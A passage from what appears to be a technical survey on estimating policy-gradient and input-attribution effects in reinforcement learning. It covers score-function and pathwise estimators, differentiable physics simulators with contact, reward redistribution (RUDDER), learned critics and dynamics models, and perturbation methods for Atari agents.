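|---|---|---|
| 5 units | €24 | 56,000 |
| 1 unit | €112 | 1.25 million |
| 0.1 units | €1,116 | 125 million |

As the noise goes to zero, the variance of the score-function estimate grows without bound. Schulman and colleagues point out that, in general, the pathwise estimator still works in the deterministic limit but the score function doesn't. The noise also changes the agent, so the attribution applies to a slightly worse controller. In the warehouse, errors of 5 units add about €1.38 to the average daily cost. An analyst can put the noise into the agent's input instead of its action, as *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) does when it uses REINFORCE to improve vectors that it feeds to a language model.

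### The effect through the state

The identity measures the effect through the policy, and running more rollouts will not add the effect through the state. One more unit on the warehouse shelf, correctly reported, adds €2 to the return. The controller's response contributes −€1.40, which the score function can estimate. The extra unit itself contributes €3.40, because the warehouse can sell it to a customer who would otherwise have gone without.

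A score-function estimate of that part would need the derivative of the transition probabilities with respect to the state. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) shows how expected returns respond to a parameter that affects the dynamics, and the derivative of the log transition density appears at every step. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly assumes known transition probabilities when he introduces the score function for Markov processes, and lists finite differences as the method that doesn't require them. If the simulator lets the analyst put 21 units on the shelf instead of 20, the analyst can measure the whole €2 directly with two sets of runs.

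## Robots that make contact: derivatives through a physics simulator

Some physics simulators used in robotics return derivatives along with the motion, so one run also shows how each later position and speed would respond to a slightly different motor command. Such a *differentiable simulator* makes the pathwise estimator available for any number of inputs at once. Roboticists call pathwise estimates "first-order" and score-function estimates "zeroth-order".

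The derivatives are least reliable when the robot touches something, because a tiny change in a command can change whether a foot lands or misses, or whether a box slides or sticks.

### A ball at the top of a wall

Suppose a robot throws a ball at a wall. The return is 1 if the ball clears the wall and 0 if it doesn't. The robot aims $\theta$ metres above the top edge, and the throw adds a normally distributed error $w$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$ metres. The return is then a step function of $\theta + w$, but its average over the noise rises smoothly with $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the slope of that average is

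$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 3.99,$$

so aiming one centimetre higher raises the chance of success by about four percentage points.

The pathwise estimate is zero in every run, as it was for the coffee shop's gauge. Its variance is therefore also zero, so the analyst can't tell from the results that the estimate is wrong. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses the step function to illustrate this failure.

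The score-function estimate is $w/\sigma^2$ for a throw that clears the wall and zero for one that doesn't. It averages 3.99, with a variance of about 34 per throw, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 3,400 throws. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the return cuts the variance to 9 and the number of throws to about 900.

### Small, consistent and wrong

Many simulators have no true jumps, because their developers replace each one with a steep slope. For instance, under the textbook law of friction, the force on a sliding object reverses the instant the object changes direction, but a simulator may spread that reversal over a small range of speeds. The return is then continuous, and the pathwise estimator is unbiased in theory.

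In practice the estimates can look exactly as they did before. Suppose the return for the throw rises from 0 to 1 over a band one millimetre wide. About 0.4% of throws land in the band and give a derivative of 1,000, and the rest give zero. The average over all throws is still 3.99, but there is a 67% chance that none of the throws in a batch of 100 lands in the band, in which case every derivative is zero. Each throw that does land there adds 10 to the batch average, so no batch of 100 can average close to 3.99.

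Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, call this *empirical bias*. An estimator has it if, with probability at least $1-\beta$, its estimates fall within a distance $S$ of some value that is at least $\Delta$ from the truth. For the throw, $\beta$ is 0.004, $\Delta$ is 3.99 and $S$ is zero. They also prove that the true variance must be large when $\beta$ is small. For the throw it is about 4,000, compared with 34 for the score function. The analyst can compute only the sample variance, which is usually zero.

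Making the simulator more realistic makes this worse, since a narrower band is closer to real friction. Rounding off a corner has the same drawback. Suh and colleagues put a dome on top of a rectangular wall, which removed the jump in the ball's path but left a very steep response.

### Accurate motion, wrong derivative

A simulator with fixed time steps can also get a derivative wrong while getting the motion almost right. Suppose a ball starts one metre above the floor, falls at a steady one metre per second (ignoring gravity) and bounces back at the same speed. After 1.5 seconds it is half a metre up. Starting it one centimetre higher delays the bounce and leaves it one centimetre lower at 1.5 seconds, so the true derivative of its height at that time with respect to its starting height is −1.

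Suppose the simulator takes steps of 0.01 seconds and reverses the ball's velocity at the first step that would carry it through the floor. For almost every starting height, a tiny upward shift doesn't change which step that is, so the whole path moves up by the same amount and the derivative is +1. The true effect comes from jumps in the final height. Each extra centimetre of starting height moves the bounce to the next step, which lowers the final height by two centimetres. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller but proportionally more frequent, so the derivative stays at +1 even as the error in the height disappears.

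*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by David Stewart and Mihai Anitescu that such errors can persist at any step size in systems with discontinuous dynamics. *Ostrich* (2026) warns that derivatives through stiff contact are often biased, noisy or of the wrong sign. A simulator can avoid the error in the bouncing ball by computing the exact moment of impact. An analyst can also catch it by raising the ball ten centimetres and rerunning the simulation.

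Sometimes the derivative is correct but unhelpful. If a robot's hand stops short of a box, a slightly different command still doesn't move the box, so the derivative of the box's position is zero. Many developers therefore let contact forces act across a small gap. *DiffContact* (2026) keeps the realistic contact in the forward run and relaxes it only when computing derivatives, much as Che and colleagues did for queues. Those derivatives help guide a robot towards the box during training, but using them for attribution would credit a command with moving a box that the hand never touched.

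### Why long runs make the variance explode

Even without a single jump, pathwise estimates can become useless over a long run. If $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, the effect of an early change on a later state is a product of one-step derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}.$$

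If small differences grow by 10% at each step, they grow almost 14,000-fold over a hundred steps. A system that keeps amplifying small differences while its states stay within bounds is *chaotic*.

For example, suppose the angle of a pointer on a dial doubles at every step. The return is the cosine of the final angle, and the starting position has normal noise $w$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of a tenth of a turn. After ten steps, the noise has spread the pointer's possible positions almost evenly around the dial, so the starting position has practically no effect on the expected return. The pathwise derivative is unbiased because the return has no jumps, but its standard deviation is about 4,500 per turn after ten steps and 4.7 million after twenty. The score function estimator multiplies the return, which is between −1 and 1, by $w/\sigma^2$, and its standard deviation is about 7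 per turn in both cases.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose policy randomises its actions. With the random numbers fixed, the return was a smooth function of the policy's parameters over a few steps and jagged over many steps. Averaging over random numbers made it smooth again, but the variance of the pathwise derivatives still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

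Suh and colleagues give a bound for the score function that explains the contrast. Suppose the agent adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $n$ commands at each of $H$ steps. The variance of the average over $N$ runs is then at most

$$\frac{B_V^2 B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{Hn}{\sigma^2},$$

where $B_V$ bounds the size of the return and $B_\pi$ the sensitivity of the agent's commands to the parameters. The derivatives of the physics don't appear in it.

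A common remedy is to differentiate through a short stretch of the run and use a learned model to predict the rest of the return. SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic) does this, and some later versions shorten the stretch when they meet stiff contact. All longer-term effects then come from the prediction, so its errors enter the derivative. *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) avoids the long product, but it has to assume noise at every step, which can introduce a systematic error if the original system has none.

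### Mixing the two estimators

Since each estimator works where the other is weak, several groups have combined them. If $\hat g_1$ is the pathwise estimate and $\hat g_0$ the score-function estimate, the mixture is

$$\alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,$$

with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

*Inverse-variance weighting*, which Paavo Parmas and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018, sets $\alpha = V_0/(V_0+V_1)$, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of $\hat g_0$ and $\hat g_1$. If the variances are known, this gives the least noisy mixture of two unbiased, uncorrelated estimates. Here the analyst has to estimate the variances from the sample, and empirical bias makes the method fail. When all 100 throws give a pathwise derivative of zero, the estimate of $V_1$ is zero, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the mixture is zero. When a throw lands in the one-millimetre band, the estimate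 of $V_1$ is very large and nearly all the weight goes to the score function. Averaged over both cases, the mixture gives about 1.3, a third of the true derivative.

Suh and colleagues add a check on accuracy. The analyst chooses a tolerable error $\gamma$ and computes a bound $\varepsilon$ that the error of the score-function estimate will probably not exceed. If $B$ is the distance between the two estimates, $\alpha$ must satisfy

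$$\varepsilon + \alpha B \le \gamma.$$

If the $\alpha$ from inverse-variance weighting exceeds this limit, the rule lowers it to $(\gamma-\varepsilon)/B$. While $\alpha$ is within the limit, the error of the mixture stays below $\gamma$ with at least the probability that $\varepsilon$ holds. If $\varepsilon$ alone exceeds $\gamma$, there are too few samples to guarantee that accuracy, and the rule falls back on the score function as the cautious choice.

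The rule still accepts as much bias as the tolerance allows. At the edge of the wall $B$ is about 4, so with $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\varepsilon = 0.15$ the rule gives the pathwise estimate of zero a weight of 0.1, and the mixture is about 10% too low on average. Choosing $\gamma$ is also awkward because it is in the units of the derivative, which differ from task to task.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, replace the comparison of estimates with a test for hidden jumps. If the returns $f$ vary a lot between noisy runs, then on a smooth function the derivatives must either be large on average or vary as well. Their test trusts the pathwise estimates only if

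$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; \frac{2(1-c)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\|\bar g\|^2.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the sample variance of the pathwise derivatives, $\varepsilon_v$ is an allowance for error in $\hat v$, and $\bar g$ is the average of the derivatives. The constant $c$, which Onoda and colleagues set to 0.3, limits how far the function may depart from a quadratic. The method uses inverse-variance weighting if the inequality holds and the score function alone otherwise.

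At the edge of the wall, half the throws succeed, so the variance of the return is 0.25. The right-hand side is $2 \times 0.7 \times 25 = 35$ and the left-hand side is zero, so the test correctly rejects the pathwise estimates. The test uses only returns and derivatives, not the noisy score-function terms. In a toy problem with 128 inputs, the statistic behind Suh and colleagues' rule needed about 65 times as many samples as this test for the same relative precision.

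A further method, by Scheffler and colleagues (2026) as described by Beker and colleagues, corrects the pathwise average instead of switching away from it. If the analyst knows where the jumps are, a formula adds their contribution; otherwise, a score-function term estimates what the ordinary derivatives leave out. The corrected average is an unbiased estimate of the derivative of the noise-averaged return.

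### What happened when robots trained on these estimates

Suh and colleagues compared the estimators on small simulated tasks. In one, a robot pushes a block into a second block so that it stops at a target, and a spring models the collision. The pathwise estimator did better than the score function when the spring was soft (a constant of 10) but worse when it was stiff (1,000). In a tennis-like game, a paddle with 21 adjustable parameters had to bounce balls to a target over 200 time steps. The policy trained on pathwise estimates still missed many of the balls, while the policies trained with the score function and the mixture learned to return them.

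Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments, added plain inverse-variance weighting, and then ran experiments on Ant and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. To provoke the problem, they made the ground contact ten times as stiff as usual for Ant and fifty times for Hopper.

| Task | Pathwise alone | Inverse-variance weighting | Suh and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing past a wall | held up by the jump | held up by the jump | gets past it |
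| Pushing a block with friction | stalls | stalls | keeps improving |
| Tennis | stalls | stalls | keeps improving |
| Ant, stiff contact | poor | good | about the same |
| Hopper, stiff contact | worse than the score function | good | good, but no better |

On the first three tasks, the new test did about as well as the older rule and was much easier to tune. The older rule needed values of $\gamma$ between 0.005 and 100 million across the experiments, while any $c$ from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar optimisation results. The new test also worked with small samples, whereas the older rule, given only ten throws at the wall, used the score function everywhere, even where the pathwise estimate would have been better.

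On Ant and Hopper, by contrast, the best method was a version of inverse-variance weighting that sets a separate weight for every time step and motor, with no test for jumps. Onoda and colleagues also tried the older rule with values of $\gamma$ from 10 to a million, but none consistently beat plain inverse-variance weighting. They conclude that variance is the main obstacle on such standard robotics tasks and that empirical bias matters little. They had expected biased derivatives on the stiff-spring task, but bias seemed to matter little there too, since both detection methods produced weights close to the inverse-variance ones.

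The finding is useful for training robots, but it is weaker evidence about the derivatives themselves. On Ant and Hopper, the researchers compared rewards, not errors in the derivatives, and didn't apply their own jump test. A detection rule built on a noisy estimate could fail to help even if there were bias to detect.

In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also try to reduce variance, on a humanoid robot. Whenever a foot presses on the ground with more than 400 newtons of force, their simulator makes ten copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and speeds, runs them for two control steps, and continues from their average. Training this way needed less than a tenth as many simulated samples as PPO to reach similar rewards, while SHAC without the averaging stalled. The policies also worked on a real robot.

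Policies needed to train with stiff contact to transfer to another simulator. There, those trained with the softest contact fell in all 20 test runs, while those trained with the stiffest never fell. Aditya and colleagues kept even the stiffest contact continuous, because averaging derivatives can't generally recover the effect of a jump.

### From policy parameters to observations

All these training methods differentiate with respect to the parameters of a policy. To see what carries over to an observation, suppose a robot without memory computes its command as $a_k = \mu_\theta(o_k)$. The derivatives of one run's return $G$ are

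$$\frac{dG}{d\theta} = \sum_k \frac{dG}{da_k}\,\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(o_k)}{\partial\theta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dG}{do_t} = \frac{dG}{da_t}\,\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(o_t)}{\partial o_t}.$$

The simulator affects both derivatives through the same factor, the effect of a command on the return. Jumps, steep slopes, time-step errors and chaos all affect that factor, so they also spoil derivatives with respect to an observation.

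The score-function and pathwise estimators compare differently when the derivative is taken with respect to one observation instead of a policy parameter. A policy parameter affects every command in the run, so the bound on the score-function estimator's variance includes the number of steps $H$. A change to one observation affects only one noisy draw of a command, so $H$ drops out of the bound. The pathwise estimator does not benefit in the same way, because the altered command still acts through every later collision.

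The factor $dG/da_t$ also has to include the robot's later reactions. If a misread sensor pushes the robot off course, its next camera image shows the error and the robot corrects itself. Differentiating that loop requires the derivative of the camera image with respect to the robot's position. You, Liu and Abraham (2025), in *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, tried this with a differentiable renderer. On three-dimensional tasks the gradients could quickly exceed $10^{15}$, which made them pure noise. When they left out the terms that pass through the image, a simulated humanoid learned to run within four hours.

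The terms for later observations can account for most of an attribution. Suppose a cart corrects half of the displacement it sees at each step, and one reading is off by 10 centimetres. The cart moves 5 centimetres off its line, then returns to 2.5, 1.25 and so on, so its displacements over the next 20 steps add up to about 10 centimetres. Without those terms, the calculation leaves the cart 5 centimetres off for all 20 steps, giving a total of 100 centimetres, which is ten times too large.

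Training can also work despite errors in individual gradient components that would make an attribution wrong. Suppose a return rises by 8 for every metre of one reading and jumps by 1 when another reading crosses zero, and both readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true derivatives of the expected return at the crossing are 8 and 3.99. Onoda and colleagues' test is applied to the gradient as a whole, so the large smooth part hides the jump. The right-hand side of the inequality is about −3.4, and the test passes. Inverse-variance weighting then puts all its weight on the pathwise estimates of 8 and 0. An optimiser would still move in a direction that increases the return, but an attribution would give the second reading no credit.

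The attribution also depends on the amount of noise. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, noise serves partly to smooth the problem, and a robot in use may not have it. Suppose the wall reading makes a robot aim 5 centimetres above the edge, where a reference reading would have made it aim 5 centimetres below. Without noise, the reading changes certain failure into certain success, so its attribution is 1. With 10 centimetres of noise, integrating the correct derivative between the two aims gives 0.38, which is right only for a robot whose throws vary that much. Integrating the pathwise derivative gives zero in both cases.

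A differentiable simulator can also supply derivatives with respect to the robot's true state, which the score function for its actions can't provide. Aditya and colleagues computed how a humanoid's vertical speed depends on the height of its pelvis a moment earlier. Near a hard footfall, this derivative differed markedly between slightly different copies of the robot. An analyst who can choose the starting state can also add noise to it and estimate its effect with a score function. Suh and colleagues did this for the starting position of a double pendulum, which is chaotic, and found that the variance of the pathwise estimate overtook that of the score-function estimate as the run grew longer.

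## Delayed rewards: derivatives through a learned model of the return

Most environments have no differentiable simulator, but an analyst can train a neural network on recorded episodes to predict the return, and then differentiate the network with respect to the observations. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that many training algorithms handle a non-differentiable environment in a similar way, by predicting its rewards. The derivatives show how the observations affect the network's prediction, which may not match what the environment would do.

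### Moving a reward to the step that earned it

A learned model of the return is most attractive when rewards arrive late. Suppose an agent in a maze must pick up a key to open a treasure room hundreds of steps later, and its only reward is one point for the treasure. Temporal-difference learning, which corrects each step's predicted return using the prediction at the next step, carries information about the treasure backwards very slowly. Monte Carlo learning uses complete returns, so its estimate of the value of picking up the key includes noise from everything that happened afterwards.

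Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. The network reads the states and actions of an episode and predicts the episode's return after every step. If $\hat g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, that step receives a new reward of

$$\hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the prediction starts at 0.2, rises to 0.7 when the agent picks up the key, and stays there until the agent reaches the treasure. The first step then gets 0.2, picking up the key gets 0.5, and a correction at the end supplies the remaining 0.3. This correction makes the shares add up to the actual return even when the predictions are poor, so completeness is not evidence of accuracy.

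Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards in this way leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also show what the ideal shares are. When an episode's only reward comes at the end, the expected share of step $t$ should be

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The agent can then learn which actions are good by averaging immediate rewards, because it expects nothing further from later steps.

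Even the ideal shares reflect luck as well as the agent's choices. If a guard wanders away from the treasure room and the chance of success rises from 0.7 to 0.9, that step gets a share of 0.2 whatever the agent did. This doesn't distort learning, because every action available in the new state gets the same bonus. To attribute the return to the agent's choices, an analyst would have to subtract the average $Q$ value of the actions available in that state.

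The paper also considers calculating contributions from the final prediction, using either integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs. Both methods use information from later in the episode to score an earlier step, which can make the new rewards noisier, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences between predictions. They reject plain derivatives because these measure only the effect of a slight change, and so can miss an action that contributed a lot.

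A network that takes whole states as input can also assign credit to the wrong step. The agent still has the key when it reaches the treasure room, so the network can predict success from the last state alone and ignore the step where the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To prevent it, they feed the network the changes between successive states. The entry for the key is then nonzero only at the step where the agent takes it, so the network has to store that event in memory.

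These methods divide a return among time steps. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation could also divide it among the pixels of one observation, but those scores would not measure each pixel's effect on the return through the policy. The network's inputs include the recorded actions, and each pixel's score is computed with those actions held fixed. An observation can affect the return only by changing the agent's actions, so with the actions fixed, every pixel's effect through the policy is zero. A nonzero score shows only that the pixel helps the network predict the return.

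### Results on delayed rewards

In one of the paper's artificial tasks, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its return. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other first two moves earn 50 immediately. RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes on average to reach 90% of the best possible return. The fastest competing method, which adds guiding rewards to the original ones, needed about 35,900, and a standard temporal-difference method needed about 273,000.

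Arjona-Medina and colleagues then added RUDDER to PPO and trained agents on 52 Atari games. The final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and higher or equal without it in the other 23. Bowling, Seaquest, Solaris and Venture are the four games that they selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
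| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

In Bowling, the points arrive at the end of a turn, and the network reassigned them to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. In Hero, it produced spurious rewards. In Double Dunk, the researchers found the explaining-away effect.

The scores are good evidence that RUDDER helps agents learn from delayed rewards, but weaker evidence that its shares are correct. Even wrong shares leave the optimal policies unchanged, so an agent can improve while the network misjudges many individual steps. The researchers confirmed by eye that the rewards in Bowling and Venture had moved to sensible places.

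*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors to RUDDER. One fits step rewards that add up to the episode's return, and another fits them using only a random selection of steps. A third, called IRCR, gives every step an equal share of the return. Equal shares can still help an agent learn, because good actions occur more often in successful episodes and so collect more reward over many episodes. But they don't show which step mattered in a particular episode.

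Researchers still compare new methods with RUDDER and build on it. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) compares its method with RUDDER and with LaRe, a 2025 method in which a language model works out the factors that make up the reward. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a graph of explanations to decide where in the episode to place a reward, without changing the total. *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes rewards among segments of a reasoning model's text. It avoids sampling new continuations for every segment, because that would be too slow during training or would require coarser segments.

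### The gradient of a value network

Many agents already have a *value network*, or critic, which predicts the return from the current observation. The gradient of this prediction with respect to the observation is the easiest substitute to compute, since it needs no new training and one pass through the network gives a number for every input. But it can assign a large share of the return to an input the agent never uses.

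Suppose a delivery van earns €5 and uses one litre of fuel for each parcel it delivers. Its route has 40 stops, and it starts the day with anything from 0 to 40 litres. The agent drives the route in order until it finishes or runs out of fuel, and its policy ignores the fuel gauge. An accurate value network still has to use the gauge, because the expected return at the start of the day is €5 times the reading. If the gauge shows 10 litres and the reference input is 30, the network's attribution to the gauge is −€100. But the gauge has no effect on the return through the policy, because an agent shown 30 litres with 10 litres in the tank would still deliver ten parcels and then stop.

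In this example the −€100 is correct for the effect through the state, because 20 more litres would earn another €100. But this depends on there being only one gauge. If the van has two gauges that always agree, a network can predict the return equally well in many ways:

| Predicted return | Share of first gauge | Share of second gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × first gauge | −€100 | €0 |
| 5 × second gauge | €0 | −€100 |
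| 10 × first gauge − 5 × second gauge | −€200 | +€100 |

All three networks are exactly right on every recorded day, so more data of the same kind can't determine which attribution is correct.

A value network can also make errors that do not affect the agent's behaviour. *Understanding RL Vision* analyses an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent's network sometimes responded as if it had detected a feature that was not in the image. These false detections explained some errors in the predicted return, but they were too brief to affect what the agent did.

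The analyst can avoid the fuel-gauge error by using the learned model only in place of the environment and keeping the real policy in the calculation. If the agent chooses a continuous action $a = \mu(o)$, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ is a learned prediction of the return, the derivative for one input $o_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mu(o)}{\partial o_i}\cdot\nabla_a \hat Q(s,a).$$

The state $s$ stays fixed, even if the network receives it as the same observation. The van's policy ignores the gauge, so the first factor is zero and the gauge's attribution is zero.

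### Accurate values, wrong derivatives

A network can predict returns almost perfectly and still have useless derivatives. In the warehouse, the true slope at a gauge reading of 20 was −€1.40 per unit. Suppose a network's prediction at reading $o$ equals the true expected return plus a small, fast ripple:

$$0.5\,\sin\big(10(o-20)\big).$$

The prediction is never wrong by more than 50 cents, on an expected cost of €178. But the slope of the ripple at a reading of 20 is +€5, so the network's derivative is +€3.60, which has the wrong sign. Doubling the ripple's frequency would double the error in the derivative without changing the largest error in the prediction. The ripple would be hard to detect with ordinary tests because daily returns are noisy.

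Comparing predictions at distant points is much safer. Between readings of 20 and 30, the ripple can change the predicted difference in return by at most €1, while the true difference is €19.50. This supports RUDDER's use of differences instead of derivatives. Integrated gradients protects against the ripple equally well when only one input changes, provided the analyst uses enough points to average it out.

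With several inputs, the protection applies only to the total. Suppose the warehouse controller averages the readings $o_1$ and $o_2$ of two gauges that always agree, and the network's error is $0.5\sin(10(o_1-o_2))$. This error is zero on every recorded day. When both readings move from a reference of 30 to 20, the correct shares are €9.75 each, but integrated gradients on the network gives −€40.25 to one gauge and €59.75 to the other. These still add up to the correct €19.50, so checking the total against real runs would not reveal the mistake.

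These ripples are constructed worst cases, and a trained network may be much smoother. But D'Oro and Jaśkowski point out in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) that accurate predictions alone don't guarantee this. They study agents with continuous actions. Training these agents uses the critic's derivatives with respect to the action, but researchers usually train the critic only to predict returns. They bound the error in the policy's gradient by a constant times the average error in those derivatives, and the bound does not include the error in the predicted returns.

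Their method, MAGE, therefore trains the critic's derivatives directly. It adjusts the critic to make the derivative of the temporal-difference error with respect to the action small. Training on derivatives alone tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so D'Oro and Jaśkowski also kept a penalty on the ordinary error. On simulated robots, MAGE learned at least as fast as three comparison methods. This indirectly suggests that the critic's derivatives with respect to actions improved, but it doesn't test derivatives with respect to observations.

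If the agent has only a few actions, the analyst can put the learned network's predicted $Q$ values into the sum over actions from the section on randomised agents, without differentiating the network. For the controller that orders 40 units with 50% probability at a reading of 25, the true slope is −€36 per unit. Errors of up to 50 cents in each of the two $Q$ values change that slope by at most 25 cents.

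### Learned dynamics on CartPole and LunarLander

Another substitute is a learned model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The analyst runs an episode inside the model and differentiates the whole calculation, as with a physics simulator. In principle this can measure either effect, because the analyst can change what the agent sees or the simulated state. It also requires a differentiable model of the reward and, to include the agent's later reactions, a differentiable model of what the agent will observe.

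Errors in the derivatives multiply along the run. If every one-step derivative is 5% too large, their product after 20 steps is about 2.7 times its true value. MAGE limits this problem much as SHAC does, by differentiating through only one predicted step and using the critic to estimate the rest of the return.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, test attribution through a learned dynamics model that they call a structural causal model. They use two standard simulations: CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft. The model $f$ predicts the next state, and the importance of feature $i$ is

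$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial f(s,a)}{\partial s_i}\right|\right].$$

The pole's angle scored highest in CartPole, and the horizontal position scored highest in LunarLander. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues judge that these results fit the physics. The predicted next states correlated with the true ones at 0.9997 and 0.994.

The formula contains neither the return nor the policy. It holds the action fixed and measures how strongly each feature affects the next state. An agent that ignored the pole's angle would get the same scores if it visited the same states. The high correlations also don't guarantee accurate derivatives. Even a correlation of 0.9997 allows errors with a standard deviation about 2.4% as large as that of the true values, and errors of that size could badly distort the scores if they varied rapidly with the input.

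The main comparison in the experiment measures stability, meaning how little the scores vary between similar states:

| Simulation | Variance of the model's scores | Variance of random scores |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.003 | 0.076 |
| LunarLander | 0.023 | 0.074 |

The average reduction in variance is 82% relative to random scores, but random scores are a very weak baseline. A method that always ranked the features alphabetically would have zero variance and beat the learned model. The paper also describes the random baseline as giving all features uniform importance, which would have zero variance too if it meant equal scores. A useful test would have altered each feature, run the simulation, and compared the change in return with the feature's score.

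### Checks against real episodes, and the cost

The closest published checks concern time steps. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) train a model to predict an episode's final reward and identify the steps that contributed most to it. They argue that explaining an ordinary recurrent network after it is trained adds errors, because many explanation methods approximate the network with a simpler model. Their model therefore ends in a linear regression, whose weights give the importance of each step. They report that it scored higher on fidelity than alternative methods in three games.

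According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually measure an explanation's fidelity by perturbing the steps or features it marks as critical and seeing how much the agent's performance falls. As in the tests by Li and colleagues, a large fall doesn't confirm the size of the individual scores. *StateMask* (2023) builds the intervention into the explanation method by training a second network that makes the agent act at random at some steps. The critical steps are those where random actions would lower the final reward.

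*CrystalBox* (2023) instead checks the predicted returns. It trains a network to predict separate components of the return, both for the action the agent took and for alternatives. In two applications, its predictions had smaller errors than estimates based on sampling. That supports using a learned model to compare actions, but as the ripple shows, it doesn't establish that the model's derivatives with respect to its inputs are accurate. None of these three studies compares the credit given to each part of an observation with how much the return changes when only that part changes.

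An analyst trains a learned model only once, and each attribution then takes a few passes through the network and no new rollouts. In the example with two features, a direct score-function estimate with the average return as its baseline needed about 2,400 rollouts for one observation. If a network needs a million episodes of training data, it requires fewer total rollouts than direct estimation after about 400 observations, or sooner if the episodes already exist in logs.

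The saving lasts only as long as the policy stays the same, because the expected return after a given state depends on what the agent will do next. Long episodes also make training harder. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cut Atari games into pieces of 512 steps and used a value network to estimate the reward still to come after each piece. The recurrent network restarted with each piece, so it could not connect a reward directly to a decision in an earlier piece.

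## Atari games: changing what the agent sees and playing on

An analyst who can run the environment can change what the agent sees at one step, let it play on, and compare the returns. This measures the effect through the policy directly, without needing a learned model of the return. Games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, suit this method because an emulator can run them quickly and restart them from any point. Many researchers use the software from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which passes the screen to the agent, takes its joystick moves, and tracks the score.

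### One pixel at a time

These agents commonly take the last four screens as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Central differences need two rollouts for each number, so one estimate of the gradient takes 56,448 rollouts. The 2012 software ran at up to 6,000 frames a second, so with 1,000 frames per rollout the estimate would take about 2.6 hours. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) reports about three million steps a second on one graphics card, which would cut the time to under 20 seconds. Neither time includes running the agent's own network.

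Speed helps less if the return is noisy. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the analyst changes each pixel by 0.1 in both directions, and the return has a standard deviation of 5 points. An estimate of a pixel's derivative from one pair of independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 35. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.1 takes 250,000 rollouts per pixel, or about 7 billion for the whole input. At three million steps a second, analyzing a single moment of a game this way would take almost a month.

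Maier and colleagues' emulators are also differentiable, but this does not make finite differences unnecessary. Their two versions reproduce the memory and screens of 64 games exactly. In Space Invaders, however, the joystick moves the player's cannon by changing a whole-number screen position, so the plain derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero. Maier and colleagues get a useful derivative by replacing that position with a smooth substitute, much as Che and colleagues did for queues. The new derivative picks out the edges of the cannon and the correct joystick direction, which they could check because they know how the console works. They call such derivatives surrogates, and they did not study a trained agent. Nobody has yet shown that the size of such a derivative matches a change in score.

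### Every pixel at once

*Simultaneous perturbation* needs only two rollouts for any number of pixels. The analyst draws a random sign $\Delta_i$, either +1 or −1, for every pixel. They run the game once with each pixel shifted by $c\Delta_i$ and once with all the shifts reversed. The estimate for pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{J(c\Delta) - J(-c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}.$$

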